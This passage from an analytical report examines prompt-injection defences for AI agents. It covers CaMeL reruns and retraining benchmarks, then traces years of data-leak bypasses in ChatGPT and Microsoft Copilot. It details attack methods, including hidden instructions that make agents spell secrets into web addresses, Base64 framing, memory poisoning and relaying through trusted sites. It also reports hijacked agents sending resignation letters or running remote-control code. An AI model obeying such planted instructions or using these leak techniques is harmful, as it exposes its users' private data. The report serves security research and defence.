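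Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a rule for designers, not a mechanism. As SC Media, a security trade publication, summarises it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things in the outside world. The mail assistant does all three, because opening a link sends data out. The switch in MA-014 in effect applies the rule to each conversation separately, so the supplier's note fails.

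A reviewer can apply the Rule of Two without knowing anything about current attacks, but the rule is coarse. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't send anything complies with the rule, yet it could still mislead its user with a false summary. SC Media also points out that many users want an agent because it can read their data, take in outside information and act on both.

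### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

In independent reruns, CaMeL blocked the attacks in AgentDojo but also kept the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished. But it completed only 37.5% of the user tasks when no attack was present, compared with 67% and 71% with the policies off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun on the full benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

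Both papers present rival systems, so their researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, calls CaMeL's performance penalty comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. The penalty also depends heavily on the task. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a small model summarised web pages under a CaMeL-style separation. No attack leaked the secret, and nine out of ten summaries of clean pages were good. The paper describes this as the friendly case, because the plan for a summary doesn't depend on what the page contains. "Summarise my new mail" is a friendly case for the mail assistant too, but "When will my parcel come?" isn't, because the steps needed may depend on what the emails say.

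Garby and colleagues' figures also suggest that separating the two models prevents most attacks on this benchmark. Even with the policies off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 runs. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never include. The policies therefore removed a small remaining risk but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. For some users, that loss outweighs the added security, although a determined attacker would concentrate on the attacks that only the policies stop.

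Structural defences may come to interfere less with an agent's ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can declare in its plan, in advance, that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. With GPT-5.2 and its protections always on, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file.

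CaMeL doesn't claim to protect against that case either. If the user asks the agent to follow a document's instructions, tracking where those instructions came from can't show that they are bad. CaMeL also can't stop a hostile message from corrupting text that only the user reads. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement to close every incident ticket before finishing.

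The tracking code can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not if the program skips that step, even though the unchanged value can reveal the secret just as well. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track its retry loop, so repeated attempts could leak a secret one bit at a time. These flaws would probably be hard to exploit in the mail assistant, because someone who can only send mail doesn't write the plan. Developers can also fix them in code and write an exact test for each.

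*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested structural defences on fixed benchmarks too, and that confidence in them is premature. This criticism is fair, and it applies to the 629 failed attacks, which are mostly attempts to persuade a model. An attacker who had studied CaMeL would instead look for a badly written policy or a gap in the tracking.

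### The case for retraining

Retraining has an advantage over the structural designs because it doesn't need a list of routes through which data could leak. A model that ignored the hostile message would have leaked nothing through either the link tool or the image loader. It would also have written an honest summary, which CaMeL can't ensure.

Current models ignore most hostile messages. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. On a Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, the attack success rate was 3.7% for the model alone and zero with two extra layers, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions. That is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random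 sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would rule out only rates above about 2.3%.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. It also refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, so a new release can improve on one kind of safety and get worse on another. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that score for OpenAI's model against instructions hidden in outside content, which means about one failure in 35. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced the figures for their own models, using different tests, so the results can't show which model is safer.

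Training methods have also improved since Nasr and colleagues' attacks. Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only searching for new attacks during training has a record of real gains. OpenAI now does something close to this. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside its targets, so that each must adapt as the other improves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red, fails a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections.

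The best evidence against relying on retraining comes from Google DeepMind's tests of its own models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes, their best attempts and a budget of 320 tries per scenario. When the attacking agents ran on a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. When they ran on Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in only 66 after all 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in only one scenario.

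The test was deliberately difficult for the models. The researchers switched off Gemini's other safeguards, and the attacker aimed for a random, usually harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. A model has less reason to suspect that than a request for a login code. The comparison between attackers still matters for whether a fix lasts. Argon didn't change between the two tests, but it went from no failures to 13 because the attacker was a better model. A retrained mail assistant could therefore become less safe without being changed, if attackers gained access to a newer model.

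A block on a network request doesn't weaken in this way, because no wording will get the request through. But stronger attackers do threaten structural defences by finding bugs in them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and advise against relying on model hardening alone.

### Why a 2% success rate suits one user and not another

Opus 5's result on the Gray Swan test is probably acceptable for a private user whose assistant summarises her newsletters. Few attackers would write 15 tailored messages to reach her, and they would gain little if one succeeded. She loses more if the assistant can't open tracking links.

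For a law firm handling a secret takeover, by contrast, one successful attack might be all the attacker needs, and the firm can't make leaked documents secret again. An attacker might try 15 messages against each of 50 ways the firm's staff use their agents. If each use had the same 2% risk as the benchmark's scenarios, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%.

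An average rate can also hide where the failures are. An attack that succeeds in 2% of scenarios may fail almost everywhere but work nearly every time in one set-up. If thousands of customers use that set-up, the attacker can send them all the same message. The company that runs the assistant then has thousands of leaks in one day, even though the average made each customer's risk look small. A limit in the harness makes more sense where a single failure would do serious harm or many customers share the same weakness, and retraining may be enough where failures are minor and reversible.

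### What recurs across agents

NVIDIA's red team attacked a range of agents over six months, from coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that kept turning up:

- The agent had no proper access control. Some agents held individual employees' credentials and answered any authorised user of the internal network.
- The agent had tools that let an attacker run any code.
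- Nothing restricted outgoing network traffic.
- Passwords and access keys were stored where the agent could read them.

All four concern what the agent can access, and retraining would not remove any of them. The most common protection the team found was a standing instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. Testers often got past it by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent then wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its host machine.

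Blocking outbound traffic made the testers' work slower and less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent. They could still coax it into showing them credentials in the chat. A stranger who can only send mail wouldn't see the chat, so the same control would protect the mail assistant better. NVIDIA says only that it tested "multiple" agents, so its list doesn't show how common each failure is.

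*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring weaknesses more systematically by having one AI agent attack two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running three models from other companies. Before each attack, the attacking agent had to write down why it expected the attack to work and what evidence would prove it wrong. The collection of explanations that survived repeated tests reached 117 entries in eight families.

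The largest family was claimed authorisation, in which the attacker asserts a right to do something. It appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and test. NVIDIA's testers also relied on such claims, as did the restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced. An agent that accepts these claims without checking them will keep accepting new versions, but a harness that checks the person's actual permissions can ignore the claims.

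Mao and colleagues tested repairs based on this idea. For each family of attacks, they added a check aimed at the condition that made the attacks possible, such as verifying authorisation before a privileged action. On one set of tests, these checks cut attack success from about 76% to 35%, while the best general-purpose defence, a filter model, cut it to about 49%. This supports the advice to repair the root cause rather than the reported message. But about a third of the attacks still worked, and the researchers replayed existing attacks without letting the attacker adapt to the new checks. The attacker was also the agent's own user, so the result may not apply to hostile mail.

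### How far products have adopted the stronger designs

SC Media reported in August 2026 that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. It named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and said no version of CaMeL was ready for production use. Most harnesses offered a sandbox, but users often had to switch it on. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because the article's author works in the security industry and was recommending other controls, and companies don't always publish their designs. Some products have adopted narrower limits, such as the Safe Url check and Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT and the restrictions on which sites Chrome's agent can use.

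Android is an encouraging precedent for changing a design gradually. Most of its serious vulnerabilities used to be memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent most such mistakes, and left much of the old code unchanged. According to Google's Android team, these flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Agent developers could also start with new features, such as the mail assistant's image loader.

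The comparison is limited because programmers can write almost any program in a memory-safe language, while an agent built on CaMeL, at least in the published reruns, cannot do a large share of the tasks people want it to do. This may also explain why adoption is slow.

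## What did repeated findings change in ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's two main limits on outgoing requests, Safe Url and Lockdown Mode, followed almost three years of reports about one weakness. An attacker gets ChatGPT to put private data into a web address and then request that address. The invented mail assistant leaked a login code the same way. OpenAI fixed several reported versions of this leak, but researchers kept finding others.

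### The first link check

In early April 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image. When a reply included an image, the user's browser loaded it without a click from whatever address the model had written. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page so that, when someone asked ChatGPT to summarise it, the model would write an image address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the conversation. The browser would then send the conversation to that server when it loaded the image.

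Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time and showed little interest in fixing the problem. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. In May 2023 Microsoft added a browser setting that generally stopped such images from loading.

OpenAI's first fix came in December 2023, about eight months after the report. Before showing an image, ChatGPT's web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which classified it as safe or unsafe. Willison (2023) welcomed the fix in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* but found it "a bit weird", because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

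Rehberger got past the check on the day he noticed it, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He prepared 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and url_safe accepted nine of them, enough to send the word "hi" in two requests. The method was slow and leaked little, but it worked without putting any private data into an address. The check ran only in the web app, so the iPhone app was as vulnerable as before.

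Researchers found other gaps over the next year. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it send him everything the user typed in later conversations. He used the Mac app, which didn't have the check either. In October 2024 he reported that url_safe trusted some sites it shouldn't, including windows.net, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read the log of incoming requests. In December 2024 the security company Tenable reported another bypass, which SecurityWeek describes as sending the data through a link on Bing, a site that url_safe trusted.

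Some of the October bypasses still worked more than two years after Rehberger's first report, when he used one to steal a user's chat history in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He says OpenAI blocked them around August 2025.

### ShadowLeak and the unguarded browser tool

On 18 June 2025 the security company Radware reported a leak that didn't involve images. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report, and that users can connect to Gmail. Deep Research opens web pages from OpenAI's servers with a tool called browser.open, and Radware saw no restriction like url_safe on the addresses this tool could open. OpenAI had restricted one way for data to leave but not another, much as the mail assistant's switch covered links but not preview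 images.

The researchers needed several attempts to write an email that worked. The agent refused a plain instruction to send an employee's details to an outside address. When the email named browser.open, the agent sometimes tried the address, but the request often failed. Telling it to retry after "connection problems" helped, though it still left the personal data out of some requests. The final version told the agent to convert the data to Base64, a standard way of rewriting text as a string of letters and digits, and claimed this was a security measure. That version worked every time in repeated tests. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning during these attempts, which helped the researchers see why attempts failed.

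OpenAI reported a lower success rate, 50%, for the email it reproduced in March 2026. That email matches Radware's published email almost word for word, and the user's request is the same. A separate advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), suggests a possible explanation. A simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time, and the rate rose when the researchers added urgency and made the address look like a compliance check. But the email OpenAI reproduced is the compliance version, so the accounts still don't quite agree. None of them gives the number of attempts.

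OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about seven weeks after the report, without telling Radware. It marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

### The rule against altering addresses, and ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the new protection, under which ChatGPT would open a URL only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added. This stopped the original ShadowLeak email, which relied on the agent adding an employee's name to the attacker's URL. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes a way around an earlier, similar rule, which required a URL to have already appeared in the conversation.

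Radware got around the new rule by supplying complete addresses, one for each letter and digit. The hostile email told ChatGPT to find private data and spell it out by opening the matching addresses in order. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. Rehberger had publicly demonstrated essentially the same trick in December 2023. If OpenAI had kept his "hi" attack as a test and adapted it to the browser tool, the test could have exposed the gap before release.

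Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware numbered the addresses by position. For example, "z" as the first character and "z" as the fourth had different addresses. Text of up to *b* characters therefore needs 36 × *b* addresses, or 720 for 20 characters. A six-digit login code needs only 60, because each position has ten possible digits.

The trick works because the agent's choice of address conveys information. If the attacker supplies *N* addresses and sees which one the agent opens, a single request can reveal log₂ *N* bits. With 1,000 addresses, one request can reveal three digits, so two requests can reveal the whole login code. A rule about how ChatGPT may write addresses can't prevent this, so the defence has to stop the attacker from supplying the addresses or seeing which ones the agent opens.

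Radware also got past a rule meant to protect ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and the service afterwards. The researchers hid instructions in a file. When the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved to memory an instruction to read and follow a certain email from the attacker before answering any message. The leak then continued in every later chat.

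Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the ShadowLeak fix. Bugcrowd, the company that handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. In its account, Radware doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or mention a retest.

### How Safe Url works

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a more general protection. Safe Url relies on an index of public web addresses built by OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT opens an address on its own, the harness looks for that exact address in the index. If the crawler has already seen the address in public, it is unlikely to contain this user's login code, and ChatGPT can open it. Otherwise,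 the harness either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that includes the address.

Checking the whole address avoids the problem with lists of trusted sites. OpenAI points out that a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, which is close to the weakness Tenable reported with Bing. An attacker also couldn't exploit the well-known domain of a windows.net storage account, because an address with a stolen conversation at the end wouldn't be in the index.

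For the mail assistant, Safe Url would stop the original leak, since no crawler would have seen the attacker's address with that login code attached. It would also fail to recognise a genuine parcel-tracking link, because the shop created that link for one customer. The user would see a warning and have to decide whether to continue. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the session if the user typed it herself, so she could paste the link in.

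OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. It explicitly doesn't promise that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general. The guarantee also doesn't cover data sent after a user clicks through the warning.

Safe Url counts as an architectural change for requests that ChatGPT makes on its own, since the index lookup doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacker. It doesn't completely close the leak, because according to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that an attacker could still spell out data with addresses already in the index. Anyone with a large website probably has 36 indexed pages to use as an alphabet. Rehberger suggests forbidding the agent to open the same address twice in a session.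 That would hinder an attacker who uses a simple alphabet, but not one who uses Radware's numbered addresses, since each is needed only once. The attacker would first have to get several hundred pages indexed, which is a modest obstacle.

Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and build features without it. The concern is reasonable, because the mobile apps and the Deep Research browser tool both lacked url_safe. OpenAI says Safe Url now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser.

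Independent evidence on how well ChatGPT resists leaks is limited but encouraging. *The Framing Gap* reports attacks that leaked a secret in up to 100% of trials against a model accessed through the developer interface, without ChatGPT's harness. The same attacks failed in all 48 valid trials against ChatGPT itself. That result rules out only success rates above about 6% for those attacks, and the researchers couldn't see which part of the product stopped the attacks.

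### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode stops the attacker from seeing which address the agent chooses. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that, with the mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of fetching live ones, so browsing sends no request outside OpenAI's network. A hostile message can still get the model to open 60 addresses in an order that encodes information, but the attacker's server receives none of the requests.

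The mode also turns off live connections to other services, file downloads, images in replies, Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser for the user. OpenAI released it on 13 February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans that have an administrator, and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June.

OpenAI doesn't claim that Lockdown Mode stops prompt injection. A hostile instruction can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. OpenAI has also weakened its claim about outgoing requests. Its February help text, quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), described the mode as "deterministically preventing" requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's later help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes it as "limiting" them.

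Part of Lockdown Mode's protection depends on administrators' settings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports that administrators of company accounts still choose which connected apps their staff can use in the mode. OpenAI advises them not to allow untrusted apps, and warns that even a trusted app is risky if it can post where many people will see it. The mode doesn't affect memory or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

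For someone who turns it on, Lockdown Mode is clearly an architectural change, and a stricter one than Safe Url. But it works mostly by disabling the agent, so anyone who needs ChatGPT to operate a browser has to leave the mode off and go without its protection. OpenAI presents it as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI also suggests turning it on for particular moments, but then users have to anticipate when they might meet a hostile message. The mail assistant's switch turns on automatically when a stranger's message arrives, so it protects even users who never think about the risk.

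### Bypasses of Lockdown Mode

The most serious published bypass since June came from Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, the preview runs in a sandbox that keeps the page's code away from the user's conversation and asks before contacting outside sites. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that OpenAI had blocked the page from opening pop-up windows directly, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed them. The researchers added a second frame to the page and opened a pop-up from it, which appeared outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions no longer applied.

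The attack required the victim to chat with a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built and shared. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, the old desktop app, this was enough to send the victim's messages to the attacker without a click. OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that had allowed this on 18 September 2026. Check Point then repeated the attack and found that it no longer worked.

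The evidence that this fix worked is stronger than for any earlier step, because outsiders know what OpenAI changed and the people who found the flaw retested it. But they retested only their own technique, and the fix is too recent to show that it lasts.

Check Point had found a different leak earlier. According to Rankiteo's second-hand summary, *OpenAI ChatGPT fixes DNS data smuggling flaw*, OpenAI had blocked ordinary web traffic from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, but not DNS queries. These queries look up the numeric address for a site's name, and an attacker could hide data in the name being looked up. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026.

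Both flaws were ordinary bugs in the software around the model. This is something of an improvement, because engineers can fix such bugs and test the fixes exactly.

### Did the findings cause the changes?

| Step | Was a change made? | Did the finding cause it? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link check, December 2023 | Yes; Rehberger observed it | Probably; it targeted the leak he had reported | No; he leaked letters the same day |
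| ShadowLeak fix, August 2025 | Yes; Radware observed the new rule | Probably, though similar reports were also open | No; Radware reported a bypass on 26 September |
| ZombieAgent fix, December 2025 | Yes, according to Radware | Probably | Unknown |
| Safe Url, described January 2026 | Yes, with a published mechanism | Not established for any one finding | Partly; indexed addresses can still spell out data |
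| Lockdown Mode, February 2026 | Yes, as an option | Not established | Not fully; OpenAI repaired a bypass in September |

The evidence that reports led to the ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent fixes is fairly good, because OpenAI received a dated report of each problem and later treated it as resolved. But OpenAI already had reports of the same kind of leak from Rehberger and Tenable when Radware's arrived, and any of these reports could have prompted the August 2025 changes.

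Safe Url is harder to trace to a particular report. Rehberger says the January 2026 technical paper describes the changes he noticed around August 2025, so parts of Safe Url may have existed before ZombieAgent. If so, the December fix may only have extended the check to a route it hadn't covered. OpenAI didn't credit any finding in its January announcement.

OpenAI comes closest to an explanation in its March 2026 post on designing agents. It argues that some manipulation will always succeed, so developers should limit what a manipulated agent can do, just as a company caps the refunds that a customer-service worker can give. OpenAI uses Radware's email as its example of an attack and presents Safe Url as one such limit. This suggests that the ShadowLeak report influenced OpenAI's thinking, but OpenAI may have chosen the example later to illustrate a decision it had already made. A design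 document from 2025 that cited the report would be much stronger evidence.

The reports as a group are a better argument that the findings caused the change. Url_safe trusted whole sites, and researchers showed that attackers could use trusted sites. Safe Url checks exact addresses instead, and OpenAI justifies this by citing a weakness that researchers had reported. OpenAI also moved the check out of the user's browser and published how it works, as Rehberger had urged. Engineers might have reached the same design without being shown how the earlier one failed, but they probably wouldn't have.

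No comparable argument exists for Lockdown Mode, because disabling risky features is a standard precaution and OpenAI's announcement cites the general risk of prompt injection without naming any report.

### A government red team and a one-day fix

OpenAI responded much faster to a different kind of finding. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, the new product behind agent mode. Early access helped CAISI understand the design before it attacked the released version.

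OpenAI already knew that the model alone wasn't a sufficient defence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for attacks on the model without the product's other protections. When the agent used its visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data from the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, had resisted 80% and 75% with the o3 model. OpenAI therefore added other limits at launch, such as disabling memory, restricting what the agent's command line could download and pausing the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. It reserved the right to relax several of these later.

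OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two ordinary software vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

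OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report. The finding very likely caused the fix, since an unrelated repair would be unlikely to come so soon after the report. A chained attack is also easier to stop than to build, because removing any necessary step stops it. OpenAI doesn't specify what it changed. If it corrected the software flaws, it could have done so without removing a feature, whereas limiting web addresses affects ordinary browsing.

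The account leaves the other two questions open. It comes from OpenAI and describes no retest by CAISI. If the fix removed only the software flaws, the injection that hijacked the agent may still have worked, and an attacker could combine it with the next flaw.

### The Atlas training loop

In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its own automated red team found a new class of prompt injections. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the red team's attacker as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write successful injections. The attacker writes a hostile message, and a simulator predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the message, repeating the process several times before submitting a final version.

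OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against this attacker, focusing on the attacks that still work. The agent learns to ignore hostile instructions and continue with the user's task. Engineers also use records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards.

One attack from this process placed an email in a user's inbox that instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI says its attacker can steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps and has found strategies that human red-teaming and outside reports had not. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Radware's researchers found even partial access to such reasoning useful.

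OpenAI says that the new class of attacks prompted the update and that the automated red-teaming directly produced the retrained model, a clearer statement of cause than it gives for any other change in ChatGPT. Every Atlas user received that model, so the change reached far more of the agent's users than Lockdown Mode, which turns agent mode off. But retraining is a model-level change, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. It concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which was the focus of Nolan's (2025) report in Fortune.

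OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is much less clear whether the update worked. It also didn't say how many attacks the red team found, what the strengthened safeguards were, or whether the new model got worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI could test whether the improvement generalises by training the attacker afresh against the updated agent, and report how often it succeeded and after how many attempts. The loop produces this information anyway, since each new round of training starts with attacks that still work.

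## What did findings change in other deployed agents?

Microsoft's Copilot assistants have leaked data in much the same way as ChatGPT, and the researchers who found the leaks described them in enough detail to compare. If the leaks shared a cause, Microsoft's early fixes were too narrow, but it may have fixed each leak well if the causes were unrelated.

### Four leaks in Microsoft's Copilots

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, calendars and Teams chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attack started with an email that anyone could send. Microsoft's classifiers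 for hostile instructions missed the email because it was written as advice to the employee and never mentioned an AI. It repeated its instructions under headings such as "HR FAQs" and "leave of absence management", so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. When the employee asked one of them, its instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information it had into an image's address.

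Two controls should have stopped that image from loading. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but it didn't recognise links in a format that puts the address on a separate line. The employee's browser loads images only from approved sites, but Aim Labs found a Microsoft Teams address among them that would fetch any web page on request. The browser sent the image request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server with the secret inside. The employee didn't have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, notes that later analyses found no sign that anyone had used it against real victims.

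Varonis' *Reprompt* describes the next leak, which affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and states that Microsoft 365 Copilot wasn't affected. When the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link's q parameter as if the victim had typed it. The prompt told Copilot to open a web address with private data in it. Copilot had a safeguard that removed such data, but only from its first request, so the researchers told it to make every request twice. In their test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first address and left it in the second. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions, asking for the victim's location or a summary of their last conversation.

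Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the same entry point, this time in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This surprised the researchers, who expected stronger protection in a business product. The data left through an image, as in EchoLeak. Microsoft had a control that turned any image code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete, and the browser had already requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The researchers got past the list of approved sites by using Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetches any image address it receives.

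Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) showed that a link could again run a prompt in Copilot Personal. By then the q parameter only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter, but a second, undocumented parameter made the prompt run automatically. The researchers learned about this parameter from Copilot's answers when they repeatedly asked it why such an attack wouldn't work.

| Flaw | Product | Way in | Way out |
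|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image request that Teams passed on |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A prompt in a link | A web address that Copilot opened |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A prompt in a link | An image request that Bing passed on |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A prompt in a link | A web address that Copilot opened |

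### A shared cause or only a shared outcome?

In both EchoLeak and Reprompt, an attacker's text caused Copilot to send out private data in a web address, an outcome Willison (2025) had already seen in a dozen other products. But the two attacks used different routes to get the text in and the data out, so a good fix for one would not necessarily have affected the other.

SearchLeak gets in the same way as Reprompt and gets data out through the same mistake as EchoLeak, approving a site that will fetch any address for anyone. Ravia's article listed all the approved image sites in 2025, including Bing. After EchoLeak, engineers could have checked which other sites on the list would pass on a request. Perhaps they did and missed Bing's image search. The same kind of exit worked a year later through another of Microsoft's own services.

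This counts against a claim that Microsoft (2025) made in July of that year, between the two reports. Microsoft said it responds to a reported flaw by protecting against "the general class of issues, including variants", and gave as an example its blocking of image leaks after a report from Johann Rehberger. Part of that protection held. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser blocked images from loading directly from the attacker's server, whatever the model wrote. This limit is architectural, and the researchers had to find exceptions to it to get data out.

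Prompts embedded in links are also a recurring weakness, though the dates make it less clear that a fix failed. The Next Web dates the Reprompt report to August 2025 and the patch to January 2026. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before that patch, so CoSnitch wasn't an attempt to get around it. But Microsoft didn't fix CoSnitch until 18 August 2026. For about seven months after the Reprompt patch, a known way to run a prompt from a link apparently still worked in the same product.

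Before Varonis published SearchLeak, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had been using links containing prompts, behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", to plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories. It called prompts in links a practical one-click attack. Although Microsoft's own researchers understood the risk, the company evidently hadn't closed this route in every product.

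Microsoft's advisories don't establish what caused the flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, classes the flaw as "command injection" and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. The Microsoft advisory for CoSnitch uses the same class and nearly the same wording. The record for EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, uses a broader class that covers almost any kind of injection. None describes the fix, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft stopped Bing from fetching strangers' addresses, took Bing off the list or only blocked the attack Varonis had sent. Varonis confirms that Microsoft patched the flaws but doesn't describe retesting them.

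The CoSnitch advisory credits three people, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no listed employer. Microsoft therefore seems to have had the same finding from its own staff, so Varonis's report may not have been what led to the fix.

### Retraining Gemini and redesigning Chrome's agent

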